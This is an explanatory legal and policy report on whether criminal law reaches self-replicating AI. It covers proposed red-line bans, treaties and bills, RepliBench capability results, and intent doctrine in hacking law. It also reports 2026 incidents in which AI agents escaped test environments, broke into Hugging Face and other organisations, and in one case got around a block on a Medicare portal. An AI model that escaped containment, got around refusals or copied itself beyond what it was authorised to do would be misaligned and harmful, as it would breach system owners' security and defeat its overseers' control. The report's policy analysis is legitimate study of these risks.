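Their main estimate is that enforcing the Convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works, adds in a summary that the fall was as large as 68.7 percent in countries that joined without reservations, and that enforcement could have meant 96 fewer attacked computers per country per day.

The study's appendices give several further comparisons, each as a coefficient *b* on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient *b* corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (e^*b* − 1), so −0.171 means a fall of about 16 percent.

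| Comparison | Coefficient | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 23 enforcing countries, before and after | −0.171 | −16% |
| Only the 41 Council of Europe countries in the data | −0.140 | −13% |
| Countries that began enforcing in 2006, against countries that never did | −0.573 | −44% |
| First year of enforcement | −0.215 | −19% |
| Second year | −0.280 | −24% |
| Third year | −0.477 | −38% |
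| Fourth year | −1.103 | −67% |

In the first two rows, the fall still appears when the researchers compare the Convention's members only with each other or with their European neighbours. This makes it less likely that the fall merely reflects members being richer or better governed than other countries. The third row uses a simpler design, which leaves out 2006 and compares the change from 2004–05 to 2007–08 in the two groups.

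The growth over time could mean that police forces learned to use the Convention, or that it became more useful as more countries joined. But the fourth-year figure comes only from the handful of countries that joined at the start, so it is weak evidence of what the others could expect.

The results are less consistent when broken down by calendar year. In 2004, the enforcing countries had about 28 percent more attacks than the model would otherwise predict. There was no clear difference in 2005, and from 2006 they had 22 to 34 percent fewer. The Convention took effect in mid-2004 and may have taken time to work, or something else may have changed in those countries around 2006.

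### Attacks that moved elsewhere

Some of the attacks seem to have moved to countries outside the Convention. According to HKUST, the number of victims there rose, and the difference between the two groups widened over time. The study's appendices report that, among countries outside the Convention, those with a larger share of their network connections to enforcing countries had more attacks. Enforcing countries with a larger share of such connections had fewer, so a country gained more from enforcement if the countries it was connected to also enforced the Convention.

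If attackers do move in this way, the fall in attacks among members overstates how much the Convention reduced attacks worldwide, because some attacks shifted to countries that had not joined, many of them poorer. The researchers concluded that without global enforcement the overall deterrent effect would be "ambiguous at best".

They also found no similar fall in countries that had made reservations about international cooperation, as 12 of the 23 had done in some form. Countries with a reservation about preserving data for other countries even had more attacks. The researchers take this as a sign that attackers worry about cooperation between police forces. The result is odd, though, because that reservation applies only to offences outside the Convention's own list. Denial-of-service attacks are on the list, so a country with the reservation still had to preserve data about them. Either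 attackers misunderstood the law, or these countries were less eager to cooperate in general and the reservation only reflected that.

Attackers do discuss the law. The study quotes posts from a hacker forum, most of them from between 2008 and 2011, in which people ask which countries have lax laws or advise each other to route attacks through a country that won't cooperate. One poster explains dual criminality quite accurately and adds, "That's why the US government couldn't prosecute some dude in the Philippines". About ten years after the Love Bug, the case was still known among people thinking about committing similar crimes. But other posters insist that nobody gets caught, and because the researchers picked the posts as illustrations, we can't tell from them which attitude was more common.

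### How far to trust the estimate

The study's main weakness is that countries chose when to join the Convention. A government that ratifies a cybercrime treaty may also be training police and pressing internet providers to improve their defences in the same years. The study accounts for steady trends, but not for a burst of such activity that coincides with ratification. In most versions of the analysis, countries that passed more national computer-crime laws had fewer attacks whether or not they joined the Convention, so a country acting alone could get some of the benefit. Of the 106 countries, 46 passed such laws between 2004 and 2008 without ratifying the Convention, and 37 did neither.

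Wang and Kim (2009) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *Cyber Attacks*, using data from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007. They counted attacks by the country they came from instead of the country they hit, and estimated that joining the Convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 15.8 to 24.8 percent. Both also worked on the later study, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does use a different measure.

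More recent evidence about deterrence is less encouraging, though it doesn't test the Convention. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven online advertising campaigns that European police ran to raise awareness of cybercrime among people at risk of getting involved in it. They compared the number of denial-of-service attacks in six countries, including the Netherlands, Sweden and Portugal, and found mixed effects, with no clear reduction in attacks. This suggests that having a law and advertising it is not enough, and that the effect Hui and colleagues found, if it is real, probably came from cooperation that made attackers more likely to get caught.

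It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to worms. Someone who wants to knock a server offline can choose a target in a country with weaker laws. De Guzman did not choose his victims' countries, and the Love Bug hit countries with good computer-crime laws as hard as those with none. For a worm, the law where the author lives matters far more than the law where the victims are. Wang and Kim's estimate is therefore the more relevant of the two, but even that covers people who launched attacks repeatedly and had time to notice that the risk had changed. A student who releases a single worm may never have thought about the law.

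## What would a ban on replicating AI forbid, and is it law anywhere?

Most proposals for a ban on replicating AI are one sentence long, and they differ on what they would forbid. A ban could cover building a system that can copy itself, putting such a system into use, or letting a system copy itself without approval. No country seems to have specifically made any of these a crime. The AI laws now in force mostly require large developers to assess risks and report serious incidents. The closest things to a criminal ban are two proposals in London and Washington. They are aimed at superintelligence, and copying comes up only in speeches supporting them.

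### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

The best-known wording of such a ban dates from March 2024, when scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five "red lines" that AI should never cross. Under the one on replication, no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people have explicitly given their "approval and assistance". This red line covers exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a system that trained its own successor would cross it too.

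The subject of that sentence is the AI system, which no court can fine or imprison. The statement later calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A country whose rules fell short of the global standard would lose access to global markets. The statement doesn't propose a criminal offence.

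The word "able" makes the ability a breach, even if the system never uses it. The research organisation FAR.AI reads the statement this way in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describing it as a call to prohibit the development of such systems. The phrase "approval and assistance" is stricter still. Taken literally, a system that copies itself with permission but without human help would breach the ban. The scientists probably just wanted a person to stay involved, but a judge applying these words as law would have to decide whether "and" requires both.

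The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists a red line on replication, but its example is a system "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", so a model that could copy itself but never did would not cross that line.

The largest campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. One of its sample red lines would prohibit both developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes an earlier wording that seems to have covered only deployment, so only the newer wording would apply to a company that builds such a system but keeps it in the laboratory.

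The campaign doesn't endorse any red line, including this one, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. National governments would then write the agreed lines into their own law, license advanced systems and punish violations severely. The organisers asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps they suggest for that date would only start talks on a treaty. They suggest either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of willing states to open them.

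### Treaties and bills against superintelligence

The longest drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group. Both groups want to stop artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their drafts would affect replicating AI only indirectly.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents a treaty of fifteen articles, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. An annotated version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first article commits each state not to develop or deploy ASI and to "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders". The treaty would bind states, so each would still need its own law before it could punish a person or a company.

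Nobody knows at what point AI becomes superintelligent, so MIRI relies on limits that inspectors can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitoring those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

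These limits would restrict the training of new models but do little to stop people from copying existing ones. A cluster at the limit performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so it would need two years at full speed to reach the proposed training maximum of 10^24 operations. Running a finished model takes far less computation. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, to run on a single chip of this class, although Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the maximum. Sixteen copies of it could therefore run on hardware that no inspector monitors, even though the agreement would forbid training another model on that scale.

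ControlAI started from the same idea. In 2023 its founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposes a ban on developing, possessing or using AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. The group's 2024 plan came closer to addressing replication. One of its conditions was that no AI should be able to break out of its environment, according to a blog post by starship006 (2024) that criticises the plan as costly.

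ControlAI's latest text is a draft bill for the British Parliament, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* of May 2026. It would make it a crime to develop an ASI system, on purpose or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one on purpose. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment. The bill counts an AI system as ASI if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

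The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. He told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of "replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. A PoliticsHome article on the bill makes the same argument. But the May draft doesn't mention replication. It names four "precursor skills" that developers must take precautions not to improve: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A minister could add replication to the list, with Parliament's approval. Hacking and acquiring money already overlap with replication, because a system has to break into other people's computers to spread to them and needs money to rent computers. Still, a modest model that copied itself onto a million machines without threatening the army or the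 police would not be an ASI system under this definition.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support it, although it is considering narrower measures on national security. Out-Law notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely pass.

The American proposal is similar. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for up to 20 years in prison. It defines superintelligence much more broadly than the British proposal does, including any system that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A new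 federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The summary does not mention copying. Out-Law expects the proposal to fail in a Congress with a Republican majority.

### How much of this AI can already do

A model is a set of files, and copying files is easy. To replicate itself, an AI would also have to get access to its own files, find a computer powerful enough to run them, pay for that computer or break into it, start the copy and keep it running.

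The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures such steps separately in a set of tests called RepliBench. It has reported that the best models' success rate on component tasks rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. In the first published round, from April 2025, models could rent servers and take model files from poorly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

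All of this happened in controlled settings, and success rates on single steps overstate success on the whole task. If replication took five independent steps and a model completed each one 60 percent of the time, it would complete all five in about 8 percent of attempts. Real steps are not independent, and a system that can retry may do better, so this calculation shows only that a 60 percent success rate on single steps is not a 60 percent chance of escape.

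An older laboratory study, described by BGR, is often cited as proof that AI can clone itself. The models did copy themselves and dealt with obstacles along the way, but they needed tools for operating a computer, which researchers had given them. Because the ability came from the model and the tools together, a law against building it would leave unclear whether the builder was the company that trained the model or the person who later connected it to the tools.

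By October 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the two lead organisers of the Global Call, had written in an online discussion of the campaign that current systems were "still not capable enough to do this at full scale on the internet". The campaign cites a forecast that Google DeepMind published in 2024, in which the median expert expected AI to be able to replicate and spread online by 2027.

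These judgments are about 2025 models, and newer models are considerably better at hacking. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, so newer models may no longer have some of the weaknesses that RepliBench found.

The results also complicate any ban on the capability itself. People pay for AI coding assistants to do steps such as renting a server, moving large files and writing a script that restarts a program after a crash. A ban on systems "able" to copy themselves would have to specify how many of the steps a system can complete, and in what test, before its developer breaks the law. Depending on how hard the test is to pass, the ban could cover anything from no existing model to most of the useful ones.

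### What the law requires today

The table covers the main AI rules that bear on replication as of December 2026, together with the voluntary commitments.

| Jurisdiction | Who is bound | Act covered | Sanction | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks or to report serious incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
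| European Union, code of practice | Companies that sign it | Detailed version of the same duties | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Failing to publish a safety framework or to report critical incidents | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
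| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Breaking rules on content, data and, for influential services, security assessment | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service | August 2023 |
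| Philippines, Cybercrime Prevention Act | Anyone | Hacking and malware in general, with or without AI | Mostly 6 to 12 years in prison, a fine, or both | 2012, suspended until 2014 |
| United States, White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Promises on internal controls and outside auditors | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Nearly all of these are duties to assess, publish or report. The EU Act also prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, but not AI replication. Its preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves as one of the risks providers should consider, and the code of practice lists self-replication among the capabilities companies should examine when they assess a model. A company that finds this capability and takes reasonable precautions has complied.

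Such duties are far from a ban. If a model copied its own files to a rented server outside the company and nobody got hurt, the copying itself would break neither California's rules nor the European code. The company would face a penalty for failing to report it or for having assessed the risk badly. In California, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury, though the developer might still have to report the event if the model had deceived the developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. The European code is stricter. A company that has signed it should report a serious security breach within five days, and the code counts a model's removal of its own files as such a breach.

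The California and New York penalties and the EU fines are also civil or administrative, so nobody goes to prison under them. The only law in the table with a prison term is the Philippine one, which covers computer crime in general. The Philippines does not seem to have a comparable AI statute.

Chinese leaders have addressed the subject more directly than Chinese law has. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects speeches on AI that escapes human control, including a call to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". The speeches show that the Chinese government might be willing to negotiate, but they do not make anything illegal.

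A survey of seven regimes can't prove that no legislature anywhere has banned AI replication. The Global Call provides some indirect evidence that none has, because its organisers have good reason to cite existing bans. The precedents they list include prohibitions on social scoring and mass surveillance, and an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans will control nuclear weapons. For replication, they cite the Beijing statement, which is not law.

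### Writing the offence

A legislature that wanted to turn the red line into a crime might begin with a sentence like this:

> A person commits an offence if they intentionally or recklessly cause or allow an AI system to make and run a working copy of itself without human approval.

This is close to the Beijing wording, except that it binds a person and punishes an act instead of an ability. Problems appear when one applies it to particular cases, although the wording sounds reasonable.

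Suppose a student writes a new Love Bug that carries a small language model. On each infected computer, the model reads old emails and writes a convincing letter to every contact, and the worm sends the letter with a copy of itself and the model. The drafters surely had this kind of case in mind, but the student wants the copies, so they have human approval, and on a literal reading he has not broken the ban. His lawyer could add that the AI didn't copy "itself", because an ordinary script did the copying. If the model stays on a server and the worm sends it questions over the internet, the copies contain no AI at all. A prosecutor would have to rely on ordinary hacking law.

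The sentence also causes problems for people doing ordinary work. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to check a program on five versions of Windows and to start as many helpers as it needs. On most commercial services, a helper is a new session with the same model on the provider's own machines, and no files move. A court would have to decide whether that session is a "working copy". If it is, the programmer's instruction counts as approval. The case would be harder if she had only asked for the work to be finished by morning and given the agent a company credit card, and it had rented fifty servers and installed itself on all of them. She would have approved a deadline and a budget, but it is unclear from the sentence whether that counts as approving fifty copies.

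The third case is a company that runs a popular chatbot. Its software starts more copies of the model when traffic rises in the morning and shuts them down when traffic falls, without an employee approving each copy. This software is arguably part of the AI system. ControlAI's bill, for instance, defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to its surroundings in ways its developers did not fully specify, which might include software that predicts demand. Under the sentence as drafted, the company could be committing a crime each time its software starts a copy, even though the author of the worm has a defence.

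Most of the trouble comes from the word "approval", which doesn't specify who must approve, or what. A second draft could be more exact:

> A person commits an offence if they intentionally or recklessly cause or allow an AI system to install and start a copy of its model weights on a computer, and either (a) the person in control of that computer has not consented, or (b) the AI system's operator has not authorised the copy in advance, within a stated number of copies and on stated machines.

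(Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.)

The student is now guilty under (a) because the victims did not agree to run his worm, although his lawyer can still argue about what the script did and what the model did. The chatbot company commits no offence if it has set a maximum in writing and named its data centres. The programmer's five helpers are not covered because nobody installed any weights. Her fifty servers are covered by (b), even though the rental company agreed to rent them out, if a court considers her reckless and not just surprised.

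Under this version, a hobbyist who lets an AI system move freely between two computers in his bedroom, without writing down a limit, commits the same crime as the student. The drafters could fix this by exempting a person's own machines, but that would also exempt a company that owns ten thousand machines. Some supporters of a ban worry most about what might happen inside such companies.

### Exact words and how long they last

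The legality principle requires this tedious work. A regulator can discuss a vague rule with a company and let it correct its conduct, but a criminal conviction requires that the accused could have known from the text that the act was a crime. Bautista's reading of the Access Devices Act showed how easily a charge can fail on a statute's wording, and "a working copy of itself" would give a defence lawyer at least as much to dispute as the E-Commerce Act's "viruses and the like".

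Small drafting errors can also weaken a ban. Clause 13(9) of the May draft of the British bill makes it an offence to ignore the prescribed precautions, but the penalties clause sets the fine for an offence under 13(7), which only tells the minister when to review an assessment. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, but a company on trial would argue that Parliament had set no penalty for what it did.

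The more exactly a ban is worded, the sooner technology can get around it. The second draft depends on the word "weights". A system could avoid copying its weights by training a smaller model to imitate it, and that model would have its own weights. The Beijing statement's phrase about new systems of "similar or greater abilities" could cover the smaller model, but a court would have to decide how similar is similar enough. A future kind of AI might not have weights at all. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website say that banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent something outside the definition. That treaty therefore defines AI very broadly, though the notes say the definition may be too broad and needs work to clearly exclude spellcheckers.

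Numerical limits also go out of date. Scher and colleagues point out that, as methods improve, models trained with 10^24 operations become more capable each year. A limit that is cautious when governments agree on it therefore allows more capable models over time.

Both drafts include a way to update the rules quickly. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of a new international agency could change the limits on training, chips and research immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The British bill would let a minister extend the list of precursor skills. Either process would be much faster than the Philippine Congress, which took twelve years to replace a single clause on hacking. But where breaking the limits is a crime, the ban on ex post facto laws also applies to each change. If a new method of copying appeared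 on Monday and the minister banned it on Friday, someone who used it on Wednesday could not be prosecuted under the new rule, just as de Guzman could not be prosecuted under a law passed after his worm spread, although far fewer people would escape prosecution this way.

Quick changes also create problems for everyone else. People must be able to find out what the law is, and a long prison sentence is harder to accept for breaking a rule an official wrote last week than for breaking one a parliament debated. That objection is weaker when the rules apply to a handful of AI companies with legal departments than when they apply to ordinary users of AI agents.

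A licence would avoid part of the problem. The legislature could make it a crime to run an AI system that starts copies of itself except as a licence allows, and leave the numbers, the machines and the technical definitions to the licence. The wording of the crime could then stay the same for years, and a company would know its own terms. MIRI's draft does something similar for training by treating any development that breaks the limits without the agency's authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. That presumption is easier to justify when applied to a state than to a person on trial, whom most legal systems presume innocent. Licensing also works best when there are few licence holders, such as companies that run models in large data centres. Someone writing a worm would not apply for a licence, and licensing does not suit the millions of people who can download a model and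 connect it to tools at home.

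## Would existing computer-crime law reach an AI system that copies itself unbidden?

Existing computer-crime law would punish someone who releases a replicating AI on purpose. In the United States and Britain, it would probably not cover a developer who carelessly lets one escape, and it gives prosecutors almost no basis for a charge when a system spreads without anyone's orders. Unlike the Philippines in 2000, which had a suspect but no offence that fit most of what the worm did, a country dealing with replicating AI could have a fitting offence but nobody who meets its terms.

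In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories broke into outside computers without being instructed to, and these incidents provide some evidence of how authorities respond.

### What the person must have meant

A typical hacking offence has two parts, getting into a computer and doing damage there, and each can have its own intent requirement. The table compares the main offences in the U.S. Code (2014) and Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* with the Philippine offences and the Budapest Convention.

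| Offence | What the person must have intended or known | Is recklessness ever enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knew they were sending a program or command, and intended the damage | No |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intended to enter the computer without authorization | Yes, for the damage |
| US, section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intended to enter the computer without authorization | The damage requires no fault at all |
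| UK, section 1 | Intended to get access, and knew it was unauthorised | No |
| UK, sections 3 and 3ZA | Knew that the act was unauthorised | Yes, for the damage |
| Philippines, E-Commerce Act, section 33(a) | Not stated, but probably a knowing act | Unclear |
| Philippines, Cybercrime Prevention Act, data interference | Intended to alter or damage data, or was reckless | Yes, for the interference itself |
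| Budapest Convention | Intended the act | No, but a party's own law may go further |

Recklessness means being aware of a risk and taking it without good reason. In American and British computer-crime law, it applies only to the damage, so it is not enough on its own to convict a careless developer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has a model jury instruction titled *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*. Under it, jurors first decide whether the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization", and then whether he recklessly impaired the data or the system.

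British law has a similar limit. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies only if a person doing an act "knows that it is unauthorised" at the time. Section 3ZA, which covers serious damage and carries life imprisonment in the worst cases, requires the same knowledge.

The Philippines now has perhaps the widest wording of all.

### A release on purpose

Suppose a student downloads a model, connects it to hacking tools and tells it to install copies of itself wherever it can. The model picks the targets, and the student doesn't know what they are. His ignorance would not be a defence in Britain, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require intent to be directed at any particular program, data or computer.

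American law has a close precedent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm he meant to spread quietly. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but did not have to prove he intended the damage.

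The student with the model also intended the access, so paragraphs (B) and (C) would fit even if he wished nobody any harm. Paragraph (A) is harder to prove. The jury instruction for it, the Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires that he intentionally impaired the victim's data or system. A copy that takes up most of a machine's computing power arguably does that. (The choice of paragraph can matter abroad. A first offence under (C) carries at most one year in prison, too little for extradition from the Philippines.)

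In the Philippines, the Cybercrime Prevention Act would cover the student too, since he deliberately had the model alter data on other people's machines. His best defence in any country would be that the release was accidental, a possibility de Guzman's lawyer left open in 2000.

### A developer who takes a chance

Suppose instead that a company tests an agent's hacking skills in a sealed environment. The engineers know the seal has weak points and run the test anyway. The agent gets out and installs copies of itself on a hospital's servers.

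The engineers were reckless about the escape, but they didn't intend to enter the hospital's computers, so paragraphs (B) and (C) don't apply. Paragraph (A) doesn't apply either, because they didn't intend any damage. In Britain, section 3 treats causing an act as the same thing as doing it, so it can apply even though a machine did the hacking. But it also requires that the engineers knew the act was unauthorised, and knowing that the agent *might* do something unauthorised is probably not enough.

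A Philippine prosecutor would have a better case, because recklessness is enough for data interference. If the hospital were in Manila, Philippine courts could claim jurisdiction over engineers in California, though the dual criminality requirement might block their extradition.

Courts in both Britain and the United States can stretch the idea of intent by treating someone as knowing a fact if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. This rule might cover an engineer who switches off the monitoring so that nobody will see where the agents go, but it would not cover one who never got round to installing it.

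The Budapest Convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country. In Germany and some other countries, a person who foresees a result and accepts it can count as acting intentionally, so the same AI test could be a crime in one member state and legal in another.

Repeated accidents also change what a company knows. Suppose an agent escapes in one test run out of a thousand, and the company does 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 percent. A prosecutor could argue that a company that knew these odds knew a break-in would happen. Courts would probably resist this argument, since nobody would say that a construction firm knowingly killed a worker who fell, even if it had built enough skyscrapers to be nearly as sure that such a death would occur.

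### Nobody's order

A company might also take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of a system that finds an unforeseen way to spread. In that case, no engineer intended the spread, knew of it or consciously took an unreasonable risk. A court can't try the AI, because an AI is not a legal person.

Section 33(a) of the E-Commerce Act is the only offence in the table that might still apply. But it probably requires a knowing act, and all the engineers knowingly did was run a program on their own computers.

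If a developer learns that copies are running on strangers' machines and leaves them there, a prosecutor could try the reasoning of *R v Miller* (1983). In that case, Britain's highest court upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, then moved to another room and went back to sleep. He had started the fire by accident, but once he noticed it he had a duty to do something about it. Nobody seems to have tested this reasoning on a hacking offence. It would also be of little use if the developer had no means of stopping the copies, though he could at least warn people.

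### Can a company be guilty when no employee is?

Most of the likely defendants are companies, and courts have to find a company's intent in the people who work for it. In American federal courts, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally required a guilty person at the very top of the company, but since 2023 Parliament has been extending the rule to senior managers. Both the American and English rules require someone in the company to be guilty.

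Some American courts have combined what different employees knew and attributed it to their company. If one engineer knew about a hole in the test environment and another knew that the agents were looking for holes, the company might count as knowing both. Courts are much less willing to combine employees' states of mind to establish intention, which the hacking offences require.

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires parties to make companies liable, in criminal or civil law, when poor supervision by a manager makes an offence possible. But the offence must be committed by "a natural person acting under its authority", which means a human being, so an AI agent doesn't fit. The drafters were thinking of employees who hack for the company's benefit.

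Australia's federal criminal code allows a court to find intent in a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, so prosecutors might not need to find a guilty manager. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have done the act. Software doesn't count as an agent, because in law an agent is a person with authority to act for another. A prosecutor could argue that the employee who started the software did the act through it, like someone who sets a dog on a neighbour. The argument is strong if the employee expected the break-in, but weak if the employee only asked for a table of health statistics.

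### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with roughly that task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. After being refused some information, it found a way around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

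A larger incident followed in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (City & State PA, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, reports that they accessed five customer datasets but that the hosted models and applications were unaffected.

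KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents raise the same problem of intent, because agents entered computers that nobody had told them to enter, though none of the incidents seems to have involved a model installing copies of itself on outside machines.

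American officials relied mainly on laws about business conduct. On 3 August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Their letter, which City & State PA quotes, suggested that the company might have violated state and federal law, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes". Three weeks later Alabama announced a subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Clough's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent OpenAI questions in September.

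Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. It sued OpenAI on 29 September because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST seeks only an order that would stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without authorisation, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

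California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims unfair competition, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and let its agents into other people's systems. It also claims public nuisance, alleging that the tests endangered the public. Neither claim seems to require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

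Bonta's office alleges something close to recklessness. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

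The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be far more, and a court order changing how the company works.

Australia is the only country where officials have openly raised the possibility of a crime. Marles said the Medicare incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. A taskforce was to examine that question, a possible referral to the police, and whether the law was "fit for purpose", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so the taskforce would face the same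 difficulty as an American or British prosecutor.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have been charged with a crime or fined over any of these incidents, and no court has ruled on California's claims. This is weak evidence that the hacking laws don't fit, because the lack of charges could have other explanations. State attorneys general routinely use consumer law against companies and can't bring federal hacking charges. Criminal investigations are often secret and can take years. The known harm was small, so a prosecutor might have left the matter to the civil courts even with a strong case on intent.

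### Does the law need to change?

Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, thinks California's anti-hacking law covers a break-in by an AI agent like any other, including in other companies' incidents. Bonta takes a similar view of the law in general. "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards," he told reporters, according to KPBS. On this view, courts already have the laws they need. A developer who is careless once pays damages in a civil case. If the developer ignores repeated escapes, it becomes harder each time to deny knowing what would happen.

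LASST's case could show how far this goes. The anti-hacking law it relies on prohibits *intentional* access, so the group has to connect OpenAI's intentions to what the agents did. It cites a California statute, AB 316, which bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The statute removes that defense but doesn't establish intent, so LASST would still have to persuade a judge that the agents' conduct counts as OpenAI's own. Civil suits also work best against a company with money and a known address. They would achieve little against a student with a downloaded model, and another country can't have him extradited over a civil debt.

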